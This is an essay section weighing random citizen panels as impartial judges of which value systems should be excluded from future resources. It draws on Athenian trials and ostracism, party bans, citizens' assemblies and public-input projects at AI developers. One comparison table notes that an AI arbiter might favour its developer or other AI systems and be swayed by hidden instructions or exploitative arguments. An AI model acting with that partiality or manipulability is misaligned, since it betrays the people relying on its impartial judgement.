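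There is also good reason to take the religious charge at face value. Socrates claimed to hear a private divine sign, and in 423 BC Aristophanes had portrayed him on stage as a teacher who denied the traditional gods. In the *Apology*, Socrates says he fears that old prejudice more than he fears Anytus. He had also taken no part in the Thirty's crimes and had refused their order to arrest a man they wanted to kill.

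The jurors who convicted Socrates may not have agreed on a reason. Athenian juries gave no reasons, and the charge was vague enough to cover several. In an extreme case, 140 jurors could have voted to convict him for his religion and another 140 for his friends. He would have lost by 280 to 220, although 360 of the 500 rejected each ground. A panel that voted separately on each ground would have acquitted him. An exclusion panel could easily make the same mistake, because some members might find a doctrine abhorrent and others might merely dislike the people who hold it.

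### Ostracism

Athens also had a milder way to get rid of people it considered dangerous, and it did not involve a lottery. Once a year the Assembly decided whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens came to the Agora some weeks later, each with a name scratched on a piece of broken pottery. If at least 6,000 people voted, the man with the most votes had ten days to leave the city for ten years. (According to one ancient account, 6,000 votes against the same man were needed.) Nobody had to accuse him, and he could not make a defence. He kept his property and citizenship, and could return to public life afterwards.

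Because every citizen could vote, nobody could influence an ostracism by choosing the judges, but organised groups could still influence the vote. Archaeologists found about 190 pieces of pottery in a well near the Acropolis, all inscribed with the name of the politician Themistocles by only about 14 people. Somebody had probably prepared them to hand out to voters. In the last known ostracism, in about 416 BC, the rivals Nicias and Alcibiades reportedly saved themselves by telling their supporters to vote against a third man, Hyperbolus.

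The Athenians could reverse an ostracism, though. They ostracised Aristides in the 480s BC and recalled him after about two years, when Persia invaded, and he became one of their commanders. They could not undo the execution of Socrates, who drank hemlock about a month after his trial. Diogenes Laertius claims that they soon regretted it and put up a statue of him, but the story is doubtful.

### Militant democracy

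Modern states face a version of this problem when a party uses elections to gain the power to abolish elections. *Militant democracy* is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the rights of such opponents before they succeed. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile, coined the term in 1937, after the Nazis had come to power partly through elections.

The best-known tool of militant democracy is the party ban. According to Baraník (2025), in *Political party bans*, a briefing for the European Parliament, every EU country allows such bans at least in theory, though many have never used one. Germany's constitution lets its Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order. Only the government or one of the two chambers of parliament can ask for a ban, and two thirds of the judges on the relevant panel must agree. The court banned a neo-Nazi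 party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD because the party was too small to be a threat. The constitution now also allows the state to cut off a party's public funding without banning it.

Critics object to letting either courts or parliaments make these decisions. Malkopoulou and Stone write in a conference abstract, *Random Assemblies as Guardians of Democracy*, that courts lack democratic legitimation, while parliaments could let a majority tyrannise unpopular minorities. A member of parliament who votes to ban a rival party may also gain some of its voters. French ministers face a similar conflict of interest because they can dissolve a party by decree, though the party can challenge the decision before the highest administrative court.

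Baraník describes the courts more favourably. Judges hold public hearings, demand solid evidence and prevent parties from destroying their opponents. The European Court of Human Rights allows a ban only if it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is a proportionate response to a pressing need. Socrates also had a public hearing, but the law did not define his offence, and no higher court could review the jurors' assessment of the evidence or the penalty. The complaint that judges lack a mandate is therefore a better argument for adding citizens than for removing judges. Müller (2022), in *Citizens as Militant Democrats*, similarly considers "courts or the people" a false choice.

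Bans have practical weaknesses too. Olsen and Tuovinen (2023), in *Between militant democracy and citizen vigilantism*, point out that few modern parties openly oppose democracy, so courts rarely find enough evidence to ban those that might damage it. Banned parties can also re-form. Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party, but a more secular-looking successor, the AKP, now governs the country and has made it authoritarian.

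Private citizens can act on less evidence than a court. The Italian Sardines, for example, held peaceful protests against the right-wing Lega party. But some Berlin groups put up posters showing members of the far-right AfD and physically pressured venue owners. Olsen and Tuovinen call this approach citizen vigilantism. Its weakness is that nobody has agreed on the standards or on a procedure for deciding who has broken them.

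### Five roles for a random panel

Peter Stone's lottery principle justifies lots as a way to exclude bad reasons. In *Allotted chambers as defenders of democracy*, the political theorist Anthoula Malkopoulou and Stone (2022) argue that a randomly selected body should defend democracy routinely, not only in emergencies. They describe weak, moderate and strong versions of this body. Müller and Olsen and Tuovinen propose narrower roles.

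| Proposal | What the panel does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Malkopoulou and Stone, weak | Suggests measures to parliament or the courts | Put them into effect |
| Malkopoulou and Stone, moderate | Ratifies measures that parliament or the courts suggest | Start a case |
| Malkopoulou and Stone, strong | Chooses and introduces measures itself | Go beyond the constitution or the defence of democracy |
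| Müller | Debates which principles are essential to democracy | Decide whether to ban a party |
| Olsen and Tuovinen | Sets standards for parties and criticises those that fall short | Impose a legal penalty |

Malkopoulou and Stone argue that a random chamber belongs to no party, so a government can't easily use it against its opponents. They tentatively prefer the moderate version. Olsen and Tuovinen explain that the strong version would give powerful political and economic interests more reason to influence the chamber.

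The moderate version seems well suited to preventing unjust bans, because a ban needs the approval of both an official body and a panel that doesn't owe its seats to that body. It is less useful when officials do too little. If an extremist party controls parliament and has intimidated the courts, nobody will send the panel a case against that party. The moderate version also leaves the choice of targets to the institutions whose partiality was the original problem. They could send the panel every case against a small party and none against their allies.

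Müller wants citizens' assemblies to help separate the essentials of democracy from questions on which reasonable people disagree. They might decide, for instance, whether a new electoral law threatens free elections or is merely unfair to some parties. If the public already agreed on the essentials, it might recognise a real attack on them more quickly. He would not let an assembly ban parties, partly because he fears that officials or business interests would capture a body with that much power.

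Olsen and Tuovinen want civil society to organise and, ideally, fund the assembly, so that a hostile government can't easily take it over. Their procedure has three parts:

1. A lottery with quotas selects a representative assembly.
2. The assembly agrees on general standards for political parties, by a supermajority. It keeps the standards for a long period, such as ten years.
3. The members divide into juries of 12 or 13, which evaluate every party each year. They probably also decide by supermajority, and they publish their reasons.

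A party that fails faces only public criticism. Olsen and Tuovinen hope this will work because even insincere parties usually want to look democratic. They accept that the assembly would need money and publicity, since few people notice most citizens' assemblies.

Evaluating every party improves on the usual approach, in which somebody must first pick a suspect. Agreeing on standards before applying them would also have helped in Socrates' case. But in this proposal, the people who write the standards also sit on the juries, and they already know which parties they will judge. A member who dislikes one party could support a standard mainly because that party would fail it. Drawing different people for the juries would be safer.

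Small juries also give inconsistent verdicts. Suppose 40% of the pool supports a party and would never criticise it, everyone else would, and a jury of 12 needs eight votes to criticise. The jury would criticise the party about 44% of the time, so two identical parties with this much support, judged by separate juries, would get different verdicts about half the time. That might be tolerable in a jury that can only criticise, because it can correct itself the following year, but not in a panel that decides who gets a share of the future.

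### When the public supports the extremists

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that a random panel drawn from a public that leans extremist will lean the same way. A commenter on Stone's blog post *Defending Democracy* asks how chambers full of Trump voters could protect democracy from Trump. The next table shows how often a panel with a two-thirds rule would criticise a party, again assuming that the party's supporters always defend it and everyone else condemns it.

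| Party's support in the pool | Jury of 12 criticises it | Assembly of 100 criticises it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 44% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, the panel is effective against fringe parties but not against popular ones, which are more dangerous. A supermajority rule makes this worse, because a third of the members can protect a popular party.

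Stone answers that the paper discusses how to deal with a country full of extremist supporters. According to Stone, who was not convinced, it argues that even an extremist party's supporters may be more reasonable than its members, and that the chamber can remove extremists who become unruly.

Olsen and Tuovinen offer several replies. People often vote for such a party for reasons such as its economic policies, and may not want it to weaken the courts. Many think of themselves as democrats. Discussion may also make them more impartial, and Olsen and Tuovinen cite the Dallas experiment as evidence. One study found that people with populist sympathies who took part in citizens' assemblies seemed satisfied with the results.

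These replies work best when a large minority supports the party. If 40% of the pool supports it but a quarter of those supporters would criticise its conduct, the share willing to criticise rises from 60% to 70%. A jury of 12 then reaches eight votes 72% of the time, and an assembly of 100 reaches 67 votes 78% of the time. If 60% of the pool supports the party and a quarter of them would criticise it, those chances fall to 30% and about 1%.

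Olsen and Tuovinen concede much of this. They say that an assembly has to start while support for democracy is still widespread, and that it can't rescue a society in which most people have already abandoned democracy. They also take up a point from Müller's earlier work, that only countries that hardly need such protections can create them, because those that need them most are too divided. This is a little too pessimistic, since a country could set up an assembly in calm times and keep it for later, as it does with a constitutional court. But an assembly that draws new members every few years will follow public opinion more closely than judges with long terms do.

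The proposals differ most in the damage a bad panel could do. A strong chamber with an extremist majority could introduce measures against moderate parties and call them self-defence. A moderate chamber could block action against extremists but could not initiate any against their opponents. In the remaining versions, the main danger is a misleading recommendation or seal of approval, which other people can ignore. Malkopoulou and Stone's preference for the moderate version looks sensible on this count too.

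### Removing hostile members

Olsen and Tuovinen think an assembly could legitimately exclude members who publicly deny its purpose, but that doing so would probably be unwise, because opponents could easily use the exclusions to discredit the assembly. They also doubt that many open opponents of democracy would agree to join.

Removing even a few people can change a verdict. Suppose condemning a party takes two thirds of the votes, and seven members of a jury of 12 want to condemn it, one short of the eight needed. If the organisers remove two of the other five for being disruptive, and the rule counts only the members who remain, seven out of ten is enough. Requiring eight votes regardless of how many members remain would prevent this. Replacing the two with new members from the same part of the pool would also prevent it, though the replacements might vote differently from the members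 removed.

A rule against threats or constant interruptions is much easier to defend than one against denying the assembly's purpose. A member of a panel deciding on an exclusion could sincerely believe that no value system should ever lose its share. She would be denying the panel's purpose, but also giving one possible answer to the question it has to decide. Removing her would be like striking a juror for her beliefs after the trial had started.

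### The European panel on hatred

In 2024 the European Commission asked randomly selected citizens how to tackle hatred in society. Bürgerrat's *21 ideas against hatred* (2024) describes how recruiters dialled random telephone numbers to find 150 people from all 27 EU countries. The number of members from each country depended on its population. Quotas balanced men and women and reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, who make up about a tenth of the EU's population. The recruiters also considered education, occupation and place of origin, but Bürgerrat mentions no quota for political views or attitudes to free speech.

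The panel met for three weekends between April and May, two in Brussels and one online, and worked in groups of about twelve and as a full panel. Missions Publiques' *What conclusions for the European Citizens' Panel on combating hatred?* lists sociologists, linguists, psychologists, journalists, campaigners and Commission staff among the experts who advised it. The members adopted 21 recommendations. They wanted independent bodies against hatred in every country, limits on online anonymity so that the authorities could trace people who post hate speech, and social media algorithms that show a wider range of opinions. They also proposed a code of conduct for Members of the European Parliament. Trusted independent experts would monitor it, according to Agence Europe's *EU consults to better tackle problem of online hate speech*.

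The panel recommended that the Commission appoint a working group to revise and broaden the EU's shared definition of illegal hate speech. That was reasonable given that the panel had three weekends, but it left the hardest question, what counts as hate speech, to people the Commission would choose. The panel also accused no particular group or party. It is therefore evidence that random citizens can discuss intolerance and propose policies, but not that they can fairly decide whom to exclude.

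The Commission had also settled much of the framing in advance. In December 2023 it published a policy paper, "No place for hate", which called for the discussion, and some of its own staff then advised the panel. Members could hardly have concluded that the EU already restricts too much speech without rejecting the premise of the exercise. *The EU is coming for "hate speech"*, a hostile article in The Critic, attributes to the panel a plan to add hate speech to the list of EU-wide crimes, but the Commission had proposed this in 2021, more than two years before the panel first met. The mistake shows how easily people can credit a random panel with a policy that officials already wanted.

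The European Commission reports in *People-powered Politics* that the discussion stayed constructive and respectful despite the subject, which is encouraging, but the Commission was also the organiser. In June 2025 it scheduled an online event to explain how it had used the recommendations, so the members at least got a public response. Their recommendations were not binding, so they had much less reason to fight over the result than members of an exclusion panel would.

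### From party bans to permanent exclusion

Several features of these cases would suit an exclusion decision. One panel could agree on the standards, and a second panel of different people could apply them to every value system, including popular ones, voting on each ground separately and publishing its reasons. Courts could check the evidence first, and a random panel could then approve or reject the exclusion, as in Malkopoulou and Stone's moderate version.

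Other features would not transfer well. Public criticism works only on people who care about their reputation, and a group that wants to create sentient beings to punish them may not. It might also hide its plans, as Baraník says radical parties have learned to do by avoiding certain words in their manifestos. The European Court of Human Rights deals with this by comparing a party's programme with what its leaders do and say. This comparison is harder when a doctrine is about the distant future, because its followers can't act on the worst parts until they have the resources.

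The German court spared the NPD because a tiny party with no prospect of power can do little harm to a democracy. That reasoning would give the wrong answer here, because admitting a tiny sect and giving it 1% of all future resources would give it the means to do a great deal of harm. An exclusion panel would have to ask what a group would do with its share rather than how dangerous it is today.

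The biggest difference is that a state can undo a party ban, but a later panel cannot restore a permanently excluded value system's share once others have used it up. While a ban is in force, the party's supporters can still vote and can found another party, as Turkey's Islamists did.

Ostracism suggests a partial remedy. The organisers could hold the excluded group's share in reserve, as Athens left an exile's property alone, and require a new panel to renew the exclusion every ten years. The group would get its share permanently as soon as a panel declined to renew. Suppose each panel has a 50% chance of renewing a harmless sect's exclusion and a 99% chance of renewing an abhorrent system's. After five reviews, only 3% of the harmless sects would still be excluded, compared with 95% of the abhorrent systems. After 100 reviews, nearly two thirds of the abhorrent systems would have been admitted,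 so the number of reviews needs a limit. The 3% is also likely to be too low, because the calculation assumes that the panels are independent, and a prejudice that lasts for fifty years would affect all five.

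## Whether people who were not drawn should accept the verdict

A judge can be impartial without having any right to be obeyed. If two neighbours disagree about a fence, a stranger could study the photographs and write a fair opinion, and both neighbours could ignore it. A court can bind them even if its judge is less careful than the stranger. So even if a lottery produced an impartial exclusion panel, someone would still have to explain why its verdict binds the billions of people who never sat on it.

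### The case for authority by lot

One argument for obeying a random panel is that a lottery gives everyone in the pool an equal chance of being chosen, whereas people with money, contacts or a famous name are much more likely than others to win an election. For reasons like this, the political theorist Hélène Landemore regards electoral democracy as a form of oligarchy. In her book *Open Democracy*, she proposes putting randomly selected citizens at the centre of government.

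Another argument is that a panel resembling the public will decide roughly as the public would if everyone had time to study the question. The Athenians seem to have accepted this idea. In a symposium, introduced by Mansbridge, on Landemore's book, Daniela Cammack points out that Athenian writers described randomly selected jurors and councillors as acting "on behalf of" the whole city, just as they described elected ambassadors.

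The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends sortition on the grounds that it would produce better decisions. He thinks voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so powerful interests capture the politicians. He would replace elected parliaments with many single-issue legislatures, whose randomly selected members would hear from experts and never have to campaign. Arash Abizadeh, who also advocates sortition, would use it for only one of two chambers and elect the other. He thinks that lotteries are better for equality and impartiality, but that elections let people act politically and hold their representatives to account.

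### What an equal chance is worth

Suppose organisers draw a panel of 100 from all eight billion people alive. Each person's chance of serving is 1 in 80 million. If they drew a new panel every day for 80 years, they would fill about 2.9 million seats, and a person's chance of ever serving would still be about 1 in 2,700, assuming a fixed population.

About a third of Athenian citizens served on the Council of 500 at some point, according to an estimate cited in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018). Members served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Owen and Smith argue that sortition produced political equality in Athens because the city combined it with this rapid rotation. A single permanent exclusion decision involves no rotation, and giving a third of the world's current population a turn within 60 years would take about 440,000 panels of 100 every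 year.

A vote in a worldwide referendum may seem more valuable than a tiny chance of a seat, but it need not be. Suppose nobody knows how opinion will divide, so every possible count of the other votes is equally likely. In a group of *n* voters, the other *n* − 1 votes can produce *n* different counts, and only one of them makes the last vote decisive. A person's chance of casting the decisive vote on a panel of 100 is therefore

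(100 / 8 billion) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 8 billion,

which is the same as in a referendum with eight billion voters. (If people knew that opinion was almost evenly divided, a referendum vote would be worth more.)

The calculation also gives 1 in 8 billion for a panel of one, so picking a dictator at random would give everyone an equal chance and the same expected influence as drawing a larger panel would. But hardly anyone would feel bound to obey the dictator. Equal chances mean that the procedure favoured nobody. Any duty to obey has to come from something else, such as how the panel reaches its decision or what other people can do about it afterwards.

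A panel this size also resembles the population only roughly, because each seat corresponds to 80 million people. Even a value system with eight million adherents would usually have nobody on the panel.

### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont is the best-known critic of giving panels the final say. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that this would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. She objects that such panels require *blind deference*, meaning that people must obey a decision they can't control and whose reasoning they haven't followed.

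Lafont doesn't think resemblance solves this problem, because discussion changes the members' views. Most of the Republicans at the Dallas event, for example, wanted fewer refugees when they arrived but not when they left. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a Republican at home who wanted fewer refugees would not have heard those reasons.

People often defer sensibly to others, such as their doctors, but a patient can check a doctor's record, ask for a second opinion or refuse the treatment. A new panel has no record, and people who disagree with its verdict can't opt out. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The distinction matters because someone could read a panel's entire report, think hard about it and still have no way to change the result.

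Lafont also poses a dilemma in a 2015 abstract reprinted in the blog post *Lafont* (2020). If a panel's proposal takes effect only after the wider public has debated and accepted it, the panel is a superfluous shortcut. If the proposal takes effect without that debate, the public has to defer blindly. Calling the panel superfluous in the first case seems too harsh, since a panel can improve a public debate without replacing it, and Lafont supports some uses of that kind.

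Lafont and Urbinati (2024), in *The lottocratic mentality*, extend the criticism to rule by lot in general, which they see as a threat to democracy. Elections let every adult take part in choosing who governs, while a lottery leaves almost everyone with nothing to do. Cammack makes a related point about consent. If everyone who wanted to take part in a decision could have done so, we can reasonably infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. We can't infer this with a lottery, because most of the people left out never had the option.

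Voters also can't remove the members of a random panel. In the same symposium, Ethan Leib asks how an assembly that only has to explain itself can make up for this. The objection is strong against a permanent legislature but weaker against a panel that decides one case and disbands, because even an elected panel would disband before anyone could vote it out. For an exclusion decision, the power to reverse the verdict matters much more than the power to punish the panel's members.

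### How losers react

Several experiments have tested whether people accept decisions that involve random panels. Winners tend to accept a decision however it was made, so researchers focus on losers.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each then read about a fictitious decision that went against their answer. The researchers varied who made the decision and what a citizens' assembly had advised. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 10, that their regression results imply.

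| Assembly's advice | Parliament decides: fairness / acceptance | Referendum decides: fairness / acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 / 5.5 | 6.3 / 6.8 |
| Against the respondent, and followed | 5.9 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 7.1 |
| For the respondent, but overruled | 5.0 / 5.6 | 6.9 / 7.0 |

When parliament decided, people on the losing side were 0.8 points more willing to accept the result if an assembly had also sided against them. A referendum without an assembly raised acceptance more, by 1.3 points. When parliament overruled an assembly that had sided with the losers, they accepted the decision about as readily as if there had been no assembly. Governments often overrule assemblies. The French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or changed another 37%.

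The benefits of an assembly appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians. That is mildly encouraging, since members of an unpopular group may well distrust officials. But the assembly only gave advice in every version of the story, so the results don't show how people on the losing side would react to a panel with the final say.

In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann (2025) ran a similar experiment with 1,308 Irish residents, telling some of them how closely the panel matched the population. A close match raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The gain fell by about half if the other side had five percentage points too many seats, and disappeared at 20 points.

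Chance alone can easily produce the smaller bias. If opinion is evenly divided and there are no quotas, a panel of 100 will give a particular side at least five extra seats in nearly one draw in five. Germann recommends quotas on policy views to prevent this, but for an exclusion panel, people would also argue about the quotas.

The newest study is less encouraging about acceptance. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham 2026), a paper for a September conference, compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice, using 2,376 respondents and 42 policy issues. Decisions seemed more legitimate with advice from an assembly than with no advice, but experts and written consultations had larger effects. Advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people on the losing side, but it did not make them more willing to accept the outcome. Graham's result probably applies to a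 wider range of topics than the results of the two Irish experiments, which both asked about basic income in a country where assemblies are unusually well known.

People who take part and lose may be easier to reconcile to a verdict than people who were not drawn. National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes losers accepting the result of an assembly of about 100 people in June 2023. Billen and Bernhard-Rump's *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?* reports on 1,552 people in Germany who discussed either euthanasia or alcohol sales online for ten days and then voted. Winners accepted the result more than losers did, but the gap was smaller when people felt that the discussion had included diverse views. Both findings are about participants, so they are little evidence of whether the billions of people who were not drawn would accept a verdict.

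*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* reports an Irish experiment with 2,146 people, in which each additional referendum defeat lowered acceptance. After three defeats, people also saw the whole political system as less legitimate. None of these experiments tested the loss faced by a permanently excluded group, which can't campaign again next year the way someone who loses a vote on basic income can.

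### Published reasons, referendums and second panels

Publishing the panel's reasons would be an easy way to give people who were not drawn some basis for deferring to it. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports a survey of 2,992 people in Finland about a real jury of 33 citizens that had discussed climate policy. People who read one of the jury's recommendations, with the reasons for it, gave the jury an average trust score of about 5.6 out of 10, compared with about 5.2 among those who did not. Information about who had organised the jury, how it was selected or how it had learned about the subject made no clear difference to overall trust.

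In the tables of Himmelroos and colleagues, all the information they varied explains just over 1% of the variation in trust, although they describe the effect of the recommendation as very large and claim that it explains over half. The recommendation was also easy to like, since it favoured cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed raising other food prices, whereas an excluded group would be reading why a panel found its beliefs abhorrent.

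A referendum deals with blind deference more directly, because it gives everyone some control over the result. Even Landemore does not rely on the lottery alone, and would connect her random assemblies to referendums on central issues. Voters can also reject a panel's advice, as they did in British Columbia with an assembly's plan for a new electoral system. But they still have to decide how far to trust the panel. Ballange (2024) warns that self-selection and pressure to conform may make panels less trustworthy, and calls for better communication between members and other citizens.

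A referendum would expose an exclusion decision to the campaigning that the lottery was meant to keep out, and would do little to protect a despised sect with 1% of the votes. A safer rule would require both the panel and the referendum to approve an exclusion, so that the public could only block exclusions the panel had approved.

A second, independent panel could show whether the verdict depended on who happened to be on the first. Suppose 70% of the pool would vote for exclusion after hearing the evidence, and the rule requires two thirds. Two panels of 100 would then reach different verdicts about a third of the time, compared with about 2% for two panels of 1,000. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft proposal posted on Equality by Lot, recommends juries of 500 to 1,000 partly to reduce such variation. But if the pool is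 prejudiced, both panels will probably be prejudiced too. A second panel also offers little to someone who has to take both panels' judgments on trust.

### What an excluded group could be told

Suppose a panel denies a small religious community its share of a benefit, and a member asks why she should accept the verdict. The organisers could tell her that none of her community's enemies chose the judges. That removes one serious grievance and gives her a reason to prefer this panel to a packed one, but no reason to think that her community deserves to lose its share. Two other answers are weaker. She had the same chance of serving as everyone else, but that would also be true if one random person had decided. The panel resembled the public, but this may only mean that most people are against her.

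A person who was not drawn would have a stronger reason to accept the verdict if her community had agreed in advance to the procedure and the grounds for exclusion, as chess players accept a referee before the game. But a group that expects to lose has little reason to agree, and Swiss voters refused to have even their judges chosen by lottery. Future members of the community could not have taken part in the agreement.

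The organisers could also give her a way to contest the verdict. *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) quotes Lafont's argument that minorities could use panels to challenge settled majorities when a panel's considered opinion differs from the public's. An excluded group could have the right to demand a new panel, and a finding in its favour could trigger a new referendum. The woman could then obey the verdict for now without accepting that it was correct. This would work only if the organisers kept her community's share in reserve.

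A group that plans to create sentient beings in order to punish them should be stopped because of what it would do to its victims, even if it rejects every possible procedure. Police officers don't need an attacker's consent to stop an assault. A random panel could still reassure everyone else that the accusation was not a pretext. But if the woman's religious community threatens nobody, and the organisers can only tell her that a fair sample of strangers finds her beliefs disgusting, the organisers should let her community keep its share.

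## Random panels compared with states, AI developers and AI arbiters

A random panel can be worth using even if it is far from impartial, because somebody else will decide if the panel doesn't. The main alternatives are a state acting through its judges or officials, a company that develops advanced AI, and an AI arbiter. The table compares all four on each source of partiality, assuming that nobody has agreed on what "too abhorrent" means.

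| Candidate | Selector bias | Personal stake | Outside influence | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel | Low in the draw, but the pool and quotas can bring it back | High: members belong to rival value systems | Low before the draw, higher afterwards | The pool's |
| State | High: governments appoint judges and officials | High: states want resources and power | Lobbying and public anger, though judges with secure jobs can resist | One nation's and its professions' |
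| AI developer | High: owners and managers choose who decides | High: some outcomes are worth more to the firm | Investors, customers and governments | That of a small and fairly similar workforce |
| AI arbiter | High: the developer chooses its training and instructions | Unclear, but it may favour its developer or other AI systems | Hidden instructions, and arguments written to exploit its weaknesses | That of its training, repeated in every copy |

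The panel has a clear advantage only in the first column. On shared bias, professional judges sometimes do better.

### Judges and lay people on the same cases

In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave the same two legal problems to 253 American judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, people had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law banned depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping immigrants, and the other half that they were construction workers. The wording of the law was ambiguous, but the defendants' occupation should have made no difference.

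The defendants' identity made a large difference to lay people. Those who valued hierarchy and self-reliance found a violation 77% of the time when the defendants were helping immigrants and 41% when they were construction workers. For those who valued equality and solidarity, the figures were 52% and 74%. In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, and lay people were influenced by whether the centre was for or against abortion. Averaged over both problems, lay people were 22 percentage points (±6) more likely to find a violation when that suited their outlook. For judges the figure was −5 points (±12), which is consistent with no bias. A small bias is still possible, since the results were less than three times as likely under no bias as under a bias of 5 points.

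In a mixed panel, the lay people's biases would partly cancel out. If half the members came from each of the two groups, about 65% would find that the people helping immigrants had committed a violation, and 58% would find that the construction workers had. But a voting threshold can magnify this 7-point gap. A panel of 100 that needed 67 votes would rule against the people helping immigrants about a third of the time and against the construction workers about 3% of the time. Most of the judges found no violation in either version. The comparison is a little unfair to juries, though, because the lay people answered alone, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case.

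The judges' advantage disappeared on non-legal questions, and they were about as divided as the public over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this kind of bias only while they are doing legal reasoning. They also discuss an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' politics affected their rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional, but not on whether to admit evidence about it. Kahan and colleagues do not count the effect on the constitutional rulings as bias, because the constitutional question itself calls for a moral judgement. That defence is reasonable, but it means that whoever appointed judges to make an exclusion decision would largely be choosing the decision's moral basis.

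Judges would be more useful for applying specific grounds that the parties had already agreed on, because that is much closer to the work in which judges resisted bias.

Even neutral rulings might look biased. In polls that Kahan and colleagues cite, about three quarters of Americans thought politics or personal views influenced judges' rulings. People whose own outlook affects how they read a case are likely to think a judge who disagrees with them is the biased one.

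### Drawing a panel from the whole world

A national panel would share one country's prejudices, and so would national judges. Civil society groups tried a global pool in 2021, when the first Global Assembly discussed how humanity could respond to the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Its 100 members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe how the organisers found them:

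1. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, favouring places with more people. China and India got 18 points each and the United States got five. In all, the points fell in 49 countries.
2. The organisers found a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host".
3. The hosts looked for candidates within 200 kilometres of their points and found 675 in total.
4. A second lottery picked one candidate for each point, so that the panel matched the world's population in gender, age, education and attitudes to climate change.

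The panel matched its targets closely. For example, 32 members did not think climate change was a global crisis, compared with a target of 33% from UN survey data.

The weak point was the third step, in which hosts in the randomly chosen places picked the candidates. Hosts were supposed to avoid people they knew, yet some members described their hosts as friends, and others had worked with them or met them on language courses. This was understandable, because many hosts could not knock on doors during the pandemic, and one in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. But with 675 candidates for 100 seats, a host could raise a friend's chance of a seat from almost nothing to about 15%. This probably did little harm on climate policy, but in an exclusion decision, a well-organised religious or political movement could try to supply many of the hosts.

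Curato and colleagues also found that the discussions were less diverse than the members' backgrounds. In the small groups they analysed, nobody denied climate change or deeply criticised capitalism. The 32 sceptical members may have held milder views than one might expect, since a person can reject the word "crisis" without denying climate change. But the way the discussions were organised may also have discouraged dissent. A committee of experts had given priority to measures possible within five years, and many members thought of the facilitators as teachers. A quota can put dissenters on a panel without getting them to speak, and someone who sympathised with a despised doctrine would have much more reason to stay quiet.

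Curato chaired a committee that advised the Assembly, so she was not a complete outsider, though the evaluation is often critical. The team also focused its interviews on disadvantaged members, so the results are less representative of the whole panel.

Members of a global panel also live under different governments. Some hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach people at random about a political event. A government that punishes dissent could pressure members who live under it, and a secret ballot would not protect what they said on a recorded video call. If it took 34 votes to block an exclusion by a panel of 100, a government that controlled 18 members would already have more than half the votes it needed.

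The Global Assembly has since become a permanent body, according to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026). Its 105 members first met on 17 January 2026 to discuss food and climate, and the organisers announced that it would discuss AI later in the year. *The Civic Assembly*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes a new location lottery that gave people nearly equal chances, subject to limits on the number of members from each country and region. The lottery also had to include at least 60 countries and slightly favoured those most vulnerable to climate change. As in 2021, local partners found the candidates, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), so the draw still relied on people who could choose whom to approach.

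After 42 hours of meetings, the members adopted 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Wilson, who works for the Iswe Foundation, which was involved in the assembly, writes that "nobody engineered that". He describes no control group, so readers can't easily check that claim. The votes show that a worldwide panel can reach a demanding supermajority on a controversial subject, though none of the members risked losing their community's place in the future.

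### When developers ask the public

AI developers have also asked samples of the public for advice, usually on how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that they used to train a small model. About half of the content of this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written.

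The researchers then compared the model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the publicly guided model showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle about respect for disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial model Claude.

The method left out proposals that divided the participants, such as that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This makes sense when a company wants rules that most users can accept. But an exclusion decision is about the kind of question on which people disagree, so this method would leave it unanswered.

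For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its existing Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. People largely agreed with the document. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. In earlier pilot studies, which OpenAI mentioned in February 2025, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

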